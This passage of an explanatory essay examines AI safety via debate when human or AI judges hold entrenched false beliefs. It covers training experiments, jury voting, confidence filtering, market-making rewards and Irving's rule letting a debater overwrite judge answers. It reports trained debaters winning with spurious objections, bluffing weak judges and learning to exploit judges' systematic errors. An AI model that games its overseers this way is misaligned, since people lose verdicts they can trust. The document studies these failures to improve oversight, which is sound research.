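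The post also considers a rule under which the first debater to say something false loses. In practice, "false" has to mean what the judge thinks is false, perhaps after hearing the opponent's case. abramdemski rejects the rule because it encourages debaters to say as little as possible. The rule would be even worse in the passport debate, where Bob would lose as soon as he mentioned the expedited service.

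#### The replies

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied that what a judge should infer depends on how much of the debate remains. If nobody challenges a claim while there is time for *N* more steps, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it for *N* steps. When no time is left, the judge makes their best guess. Christiano said that how much a judge can infer this way is "basically the open research question".

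His reply drew on rules that he, Barnes and colleagues had adopted after finding that dishonest debaters in free-form debates avoided the weak parts of their case. When the debaters disagreed about a claim, the next round covered only that claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, very narrow round. This could help a judge whose false belief concerns the conclusion, because they never have to rule on the conclusion directly, but it can't help if the false belief concerns the final narrow claim. Christiano says that the shortest debates should fall back on the judge's prior views, which in that case include the false belief.

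Elsewhere in the thread, abramdemski pointed out that if both debaters answer at the same time, they may well give the same answer, since one neural network usually plays both sides. The debate then provides no training signal. Rohin Shah suggested discarding such debates and sampling new answers, and added that if nearly all the answers are the same, training is probably finished. abramdemski replied that copies of one network might agree well before they have found a good answer. The confirming equilibrium is a clear case of this, because the debaters agree completely and training would look finished by Shah's test.

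Shah also proposed giving the debaters extra reward for varied answers early in training and gradually removing it. That would keep the clumsy debaters in the earlier example disagreeing, and therefore practising, for longer, but it wouldn't change which answer is stable once the extra reward was gone. Vanessa Kosoy argued that debaters who tie have no reason to stop looking for a winning argument. This is true if such an argument exists and the debaters can find it by making a small change to their strategy, but a debater who has argued for the truth and won 30% of the time has learned to avoid it.

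### What training runs have shown

Experiments that train debaters have mostly used games in which debaters can't gain by agreeing. Kenton and colleagues report that Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories and assigned them the wrong answer half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' own debates on mathematics problems, Alice wrote a solution and Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice didn't get, so he gained nothing by agreeing. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even though his usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

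These rules change the stability condition. Only Alice chooses an answer, so she compares the chance that the judge will accept a true answer with the chance that they will accept the falsehood they prefer, each after Bob's attack. Whether either chance exceeds one half no longer matters. If Bob gets the judge to reject 70% of true answers and 90% of false ones, Alice still does best by giving a true answer, although the judge will usually reject it. But if the judge is so attached to a falsehood that they accept it after Bob's attack more often than they accept the truth, Alice will learn to assert the falsehood, and Bob will keep objecting without effect.

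This may help explain a seemingly contradictory result that Kenton and colleagues describe from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The solver's incentive depends only on how much verdicts favour correct solutions over incorrect ones, and verdicts can still favour correct solutions even as they get worse overall. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for their starting model, which led them to limit its reasoning.

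In their main experiment, where the judge's verdicts held up much longer with a critic than without one, Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled. They had each version of Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and the reverse. Both players improved at first, but Bob seemed to stop after about 25% of the training steps and Alice after about 40%, with no sign of the two cycling through the same strategies. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' hope that training would be stable. However, it shows only that nearby versions of the players couldn't beat each other, which would also be true at a local equilibrium.

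Another experiment tested whether training could recover from a bad start. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and accuracy began much lower than usual but recovered to about the normal peak, with or without a critic. They think solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than following the instruction. This is encouraging, but the judge already favoured correct answers. A model that starts out asserting the judge's false belief has no such reward to move it toward the correct answer.

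#### How training treats a judge's weaknesses

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the solver without an opponent learned to exploit the judge sooner, and what it learned carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while the mathematics varies. If so, a model will learn those weaknesses from far fewer examples than it needs to learn to answer correctly. The judge was a single frozen model, and averaging the eight verdicts sampled on each solution could remove its random mistakes but not its consistent ones.

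More debate at least partly compensated for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. This weakened judge was most accurate when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less accurate when she couldn't, and least accurate with no critic. With the reply, it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was in the shorter debate. The reply didn't make the ordinary judge more accurate. Bob learned partly to bluff the weakened judge, which often believed the bluffs.

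It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than having no critic when the critic was frozen or when the judge could declare a draw. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. Gould and colleagues found that adding critic rounds improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

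The side experiment that rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict comes closest to testing whether practice raises the head-to-head win rate. The correct labels determined only his reward, so he still had to work out for himself whether Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, possibly because a judge that has made up its mind stays hard to persuade for a long time, which is the condition under which training gets stuck. But the judge may instead have been inconsistent, and the researchers don't report what it believed before reading Bob's argument.

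## Changes to judges and rules that could make correction more likely

Debaters who choose their own answers will settle on the truth only if arguing for it beats arguing for the judge's false belief more than half the time. Developers could try to raise that win rate by using better judges or more of them, or they could change the rules so that debaters gain less by agreeing with a mistaken judge. The most obvious change is to have several judges vote.

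### Several judges

Suppose three judges read the same debate, and each independently has probability *p* of ending up right. The majority is then right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 65% when *p* is 60% but only 35% when *p* is 40%. A majority vote is therefore more likely to be right than a single judge when *p* is above 50%, and less likely when it is below.

In the earlier hundred-question example, based on Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges, 30% of judges start out wrong on average. This could be because 30% are wrong on each question or because all of them are wrong on the same thirty questions.

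| Chance of a right verdict after the debate | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of judges start out wrong on each question | 71% | 80% | 89% |
| Everybody starts out right (seventy questions) | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Everybody starts out wrong (thirty questions) | 33% | 26% | 17% |

Voting among judges removes most of their individual errors, but when the judges share an error, it makes the false answer safer for the debaters who give it. Average accuracy still rises slightly in the shared case, from 71% to 75% with seven judges, so a developer watching the average would think voting had helped. Voting also can't change which of two answers is stable, because a win rate below one half stays below one half after voting.

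Voting protects against debaters who know that a particular judge is wrong. The truth wins 33% of the time when that judge decides alone, but about 64% of the time when two judges drawn at random from the first row of the table also vote.

A developer who knows that people disagree about a question could go further and choose half the judges from each side. At the same rates, about 60% of the panel would end up with the right answer, whichever side was right, because judges who start out wrong switch more readily than those who start out right. The developer wouldn't need to know the answer, but this can't work if nobody believes the truth.

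#### Voting by people

Carro and colleagues formed group votes from answers that people had already given when judging debates alone or before joining a group discussion. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028) and the largest in the study.

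But these gains overstate what voting added. The percentages imply 72 groups of about three people, so weighting the votes meant that only two more groups reached the right answer in the end. Individually, the people in these groups were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 61% after it, so voting added one to four percentage points to the final accuracy. Voting also lowered the starting accuracy, as the formula predicts for people who are right less than half the time, and this made the gain look bigger.

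Confidence weighting probably helped because these judges had weak prior beliefs, so the ones who ended up sure had usually learned something from the debate. A judge with an entrenched false belief would also get a heavy vote, but that confidence would come from the belief rather than the debate.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Carro and colleagues put 127 people into groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, who ended the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. Before the discussion, 80 people had the right answer, and afterwards 79 did. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

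#### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues put a true or false belief in each judge's system prompt so that each panel split two to one or four to three. Every debate went to one panel where most judges held the true belief and one where most held the false belief, so panels that always sided with their initial majority would be right about half the time.

With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, but neither increase was significant. Panels of seven ended at 56.3% under majority voting and 62.1% under weighted voting, which wasn't significantly better than panels of three. Accuracy for the weighted panels of seven fell from 63.1% to 62.1%.

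When judges had to reach a consensus, their panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. Among panels with a correct majority, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

In seven-judge panels without a consensus rule, minority judges abandoned right answers more often (16.5% of the time) than wrong ones (8.6%). Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may be more persuasive among identical judges, or that judges with a false belief followed their prompts more firmly. The second explanation seems more likely, because GPT-5.2's verdicts followed its prompt closely when it judged alone.

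Panels did better when Carro and colleagues drew judges from five different models and gave them different personas. In these mixed panels of seven, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). It is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels, so we don't know whether diversity helps without discussion.

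Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge juries was barely better, at 89.61%, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Picking judges whose errors differ might help more, but a developer would have to know in advance which questions each one gets wrong.

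Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Judge hacking means learning to win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. But larger juries don't help if the jurors share a bias, as the panels of identical AI judges showed.

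Voudouris and colleagues also care more about the worst claim debaters could steer a jury towards than about average accuracy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't address this, since their debaters argued for fixed statements. A trained debater would look for questions the whole jury gets wrong, so a jury that does well on a random sample of questions might still do badly in training.

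### Keeping only confident verdicts

A developer could discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about, rather than add judges. Carro and colleagues tried this with their human judges, using the confidence each reported after the debate. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts, 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% among those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60, met the higher threshold, and 15 of those were wrong.

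So the filter removed many guesses but left 15 confident mistakes. It works well for knowledge gaps, because judges who learned nothing from the debate tend to say they are unsure. But a judge who was confidently wrong and hasn't changed their mind passes easily.

The filter can also work against correction. Suppose a judge gives the truth a 5% chance and the developer keeps only verdicts with at least 75% confidence. To become 75% sure of the truth, the judge needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57, three times the ratio needed to reach 50%. If the ratio is less than about 6, the judge stays more than 75% sure of the falsehood and the developer keeps the wrong verdict. If the ratio is between those values, the judge's confidence in the truth rises from 5% to somewhere between 25% and 75%, but the developer discards the verdict.

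In an invented example, 45 of 100 mistaken judges end up with the right answer, but only 15 of them are sure of it, while 40 of the 55 who stay wrong are still sure. The right answer wins 45% of all the debates but only 27% of those the developer keeps, which are the ones with confident verdicts. Training on these would push the debaters harder towards the false answer than training on all the verdicts would.

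Irving and colleagues suggest a related rule that suits a mistaken judge better, in which the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Bob would then only have to show the traveller that they don't know whether the passport office expedites applications, which takes less evidence than showing that it does. The dialogues held after the attempt on Donald Trump's life reduced conspiracy beliefs partly by pointing out how little anyone knew yet. But debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain. Irving and colleagues say developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely.

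### Selecting, instructing and training judges

Irving and colleagues also list ways of getting better judges, such as giving more weight to people who judge well. This requires a way to identify them. Comparing each judge with the majority vote would catch individual errors, but when most judges share an error, it would take weight away from the few who are right.

Independent tests avoid that problem. Irving and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Stanovich and West in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, and a 1999 study by Torrens that linked low belief bias to skill at imagining alternative versions of an argument's premises. In the conspiracy dialogues, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking also changed their beliefs more. But open-mindedness should make judges easier to mislead as well as to correct, unless it also helps them tell good arguments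 from bad ones.

There is little evidence from debates themselves. Rahman and colleagues selected thoughtful people as debate judges, but their study doesn't show how much selection helps because the people they left out judged no debates.

An easier change is to reword the judge's instructions. According to Irving and colleagues, Kahan (2014) found that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge instead of belief. A judge could similarly be asked what the passport office's records would show. Irving and colleagues also cite two studies that found time pressure affects belief bias and a third that did not.

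Judges may also need to be told that a debater should be able to win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, because this lets a short debate stand in for a long one. Irving and colleagues worry that if one debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and the other shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. This is more likely when the judge already believed the convincing point.

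#### Practice and training

People may become better judges with practice, and AI judges can be trained directly. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends the 2018 pixel experiment by comparing fixed judges with trained ones. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser became more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the same judge's answers across random selections of pixels. When the researchers trained the judges on the games the agents were playing, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

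This suggests that a trained judge learns to resist some of the tricks an opponent would otherwise protect it from. That would help against a consistent bias, such as the earlier digit classifier's bias toward 8s and 9s. However, training a judge requires the right answers. Irving and colleagues rejected training the judge alongside the debaters in their experiment because it "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", which debate is supposed to do without. A judge could learn from settled questions not to trust long answers or confident jargon, but that wouldn't remove a false belief about an unsettled question.

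UK AISI suggests running trial debates in areas such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human judgments with the right answers. It acknowledges that the results may not carry over to areas without such answers, and that people may have biases nobody has noticed. In its safety argument, UK AISI also restricts the system to questions about AI research, where it expects less systematic bias.

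Kenton and colleagues found that longer debates may also partly make up for a weak judge. But their weakened judge had less room to reason, which is a different problem from being sure of something false.

### Rewarding the change in belief

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed a different setup, in which one model predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the exchange and a second is rewarded for finding arguments that move the prediction. The second model earns no reward for repeating what the judge already thinks, because the predictor has taken that into account. When the second model can't find any more arguments that move the prediction, the prediction becomes the answer.

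The simplest way to apply this idea to debate is to reward each debater for how far the judge moves towards its answer. If Bob raises the traveller's probability for the truth from 5% to 14%, he loses the verdict but earns nine points. Alice can earn at most five points, because the traveller already gives her answer 95%. This reward would remove much of the motive for pandering.

Unfortunately, it also rewards misleading a judge who is right. If the traveller is 95% sure of the truth, the dishonest debater can gain 95 points and the honest one only five. The next table again uses the rates for Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges, and counts only changes of verdict.

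| Judges who start out wrong | Truth's chance of winning the verdict | Net change in votes towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | −13.1 points |
| Half | 60.1% | +10.1 points |
| All | 33.3% | +33.3 points |

Rewarding debaters for the verdict favours the truth when fewer than about 69% of judges hold the false belief, while rewarding them for changing votes favours it only when more than about 28% do. On a question that every judge already gets right, votes can only change from right to wrong, so a debater rewarded for changing them would learn to argue for the falsehood.

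Hubinger's version has some protection against this because the predictor forecasts the judge's final belief. If a misleading argument has a good rebuttal, a well-trained predictor should expect the judge to hear it, so its forecast shouldn't change much. But if no rebuttal would persuade the judge, as with an entrenched false belief, the predictor will learn to forecast the false belief, and the system will give it as the answer.

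#### Combining the two rewards

In theory, a mixture of the two rewards works better than either alone. Suppose a debater earns one point for winning the verdict, gains another if the judge switched to its answer, and loses one if the judge switched away from it. Two debaters that both agree with the judge's first answer average half a point each. A debater that challenges that answer earns two points if the judge switches and nothing otherwise, so challenging gives a higher average score only if the judge switches more than a quarter of the time.

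Rahman and colleagues' confident judges switched 33.3% of the time when they were wrong and 13.1% of the time when they were right. At these rates, a debater under this rule would gain by challenging the false belief but not the true one, whatever share of judges held each. The same is true for Carro and colleagues' human judges in the main debate group, whose rates were 35% and 11%. In general, some mixture will favour the truth whenever the correction rate is higher than the harm rate, although the developer needs a rough idea of both rates to set the size of the bonus.

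That is a much weaker requirement than a correction rate above one half, but the rule has problems. It wouldn't make debate work when a judge like GPT-5.2 has a false belief in its prompt, since debate corrected only 4% of its wrong answers. It also requires judges to report their answers honestly before the debate, without the debaters seeing them. The rates would change as the debaters trained, and the harm rate could rise above the threshold if a debater got better at misleading judges who were right. None of the debate experiments described so far used this kind of reward.

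### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting a debater change some of the judge's answers, which all the proposals above leave as they are.

In this version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. The debate breaks the statement down into small questions for the judge. Before it starts, Bob chooses a set of questions, and if any of them comes up, he may replace the judge's answer with whatever he likes. The set can't be too large. If *μ* is a probability distribution over questions and *ε* is a small fraction such as 1%, then

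probability that a question drawn from *μ* is in Bob's set ≤ *ε*

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of the questions in *μ*, though nobody knows which. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions those are.

#### An example with passports

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely questions and *ε* is 2%, so Bob can overwrite two answers. The traveller is right about every question except one. They think the passport office has no counter for urgent applications, but it does.

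First, Alice claims that the office never expedites applications. Her case rests on the traveller's mistake about the counter. Bob overwrites that answer with the correct one, and Alice loses. As long as the traveller is wrong about no more than two of the hundred questions, Bob can repair every mistake, so Alice can't win with a false claim. (This assumes that the debate would reach the truth if the judge made no mistakes.)

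Now suppose Alice claims that the office does expedite applications. She can point to a box for the expedited fee on the application form, an entry in the official price list, and a colleague's receipt. The traveller would recognise each as genuine, and any one would prove her claim. Bob overwrites two of the answers, but the third is enough, so Alice wins. If she had only the form and the price list, Bob would overwrite both and she would lose, even though her claim is true.

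The rule therefore prevents a false belief from deciding the debate, but it doesn't correct the belief. If the traveller's belief is so entrenched that they dismiss the form, the price list and the receipt as forgeries, Alice can't prove the true claim, because only Bob can overwrite answers. The traveller is then wrong about four questions, which breaks Irving's assumption. A false claim could win if enough separate mistakes supported it that losing any two wouldn't defeat it. Entrenched beliefs make this more likely, because a judge protects them by getting other questions wrong.

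Still, the rule gives Alice less reason to assert the judge's false belief. Doing so may otherwise be the easiest way to win, but under the rule it fails whenever Bob can find the errors it relies on.

#### Which questions to count

Irving notes that his rule is incomplete until someone specifies *μ*, and that there are at least two candidates. One is the natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily face. The other is the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, which may be very different because debaters might steer nearly every debate into the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong.

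Both choices cause problems. People may well be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but far less than 1% of those questions are about passports. If the limit is based on ordinary questions, Bob could overwrite every answer about passports, and Alice could never prove anything about them. If it is based on the questions that come up in debates, Bob could overwrite only a few answers, but there would be little reason to think the judge was right about the rest. Developers can at least observe which questions come up by watching the debaters, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

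Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, raised a similar problem in a comment on the post. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, and Bob may overwrite the oracle's answers for a small fraction of all programs. That is enough to cover every program relevant to the debate. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle, even though the oracle's own answers are always correct.

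Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure *ε*, since many important questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that more resources, such as larger teams of experts with more time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers for comparison, which gives some idea of *ε* if *μ* is known. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it slightly. This sets *ε* by usefulness rather than safety, and Irving conceded that it "isn't amazing". His reply didn't address the oracle example.

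#### Running the rule in practice

Bob's set of questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a copy of Bob, called Cliff, frozen at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the developer asks Cliff whether to overwrite the answer, then resets him so that he can't adjust his choices as the debate goes on. The developer also tests Cliff on questions drawn from *μ* to check that he stays within the limit. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where Cliff was copied, so they know what he will do.

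This works only if *μ* is known and Cliff has worked out in advance which of the judge's beliefs are likely to be false. Irving thinks that could be very hard. He is also unsure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, because Bob could then guard only against errors that he can describe efficiently. UK AISI mentions a looser version, in which debaters can block the kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

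#### Beliefs that are hard to argue people out of

Wei Dai raised a broader objection in the comments on UK AISI's safety argument. He worried that debates would present people with kinds of questions they had never considered, and that people reason about such questions slowly and badly. His main example is philosophy, where he thinks people easily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so their conclusions depend on which arguments they heard first. A debater could exploit entrenched beliefs like these or create new ones.

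Irving expected theories that are only roughly right to be useful, such as Newton's physics, which is wrong at very high speeds. Wei Dai replied that an AI relying on Newtonian physics, or on people who are bad at physics, could fail disastrously, particularly if it had adversaries. Irving answered that people know the conditions in which they have tested Newton's theory, so a debater could argue that a question falls outside them, even if nobody could explain the theory's replacement to the judge. The system would then report that it couldn't answer instead of giving the judge's false belief.

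This helps only if the judge accepts that the old theory has limits, and someone with an entrenched belief may not. Irving acknowledged that his approach would limit what the AI could do, which would be fatal if success required the better theory, for example in a contest between several AIs. He saw a fair chance of avoiding that situation but said he wasn't confident.
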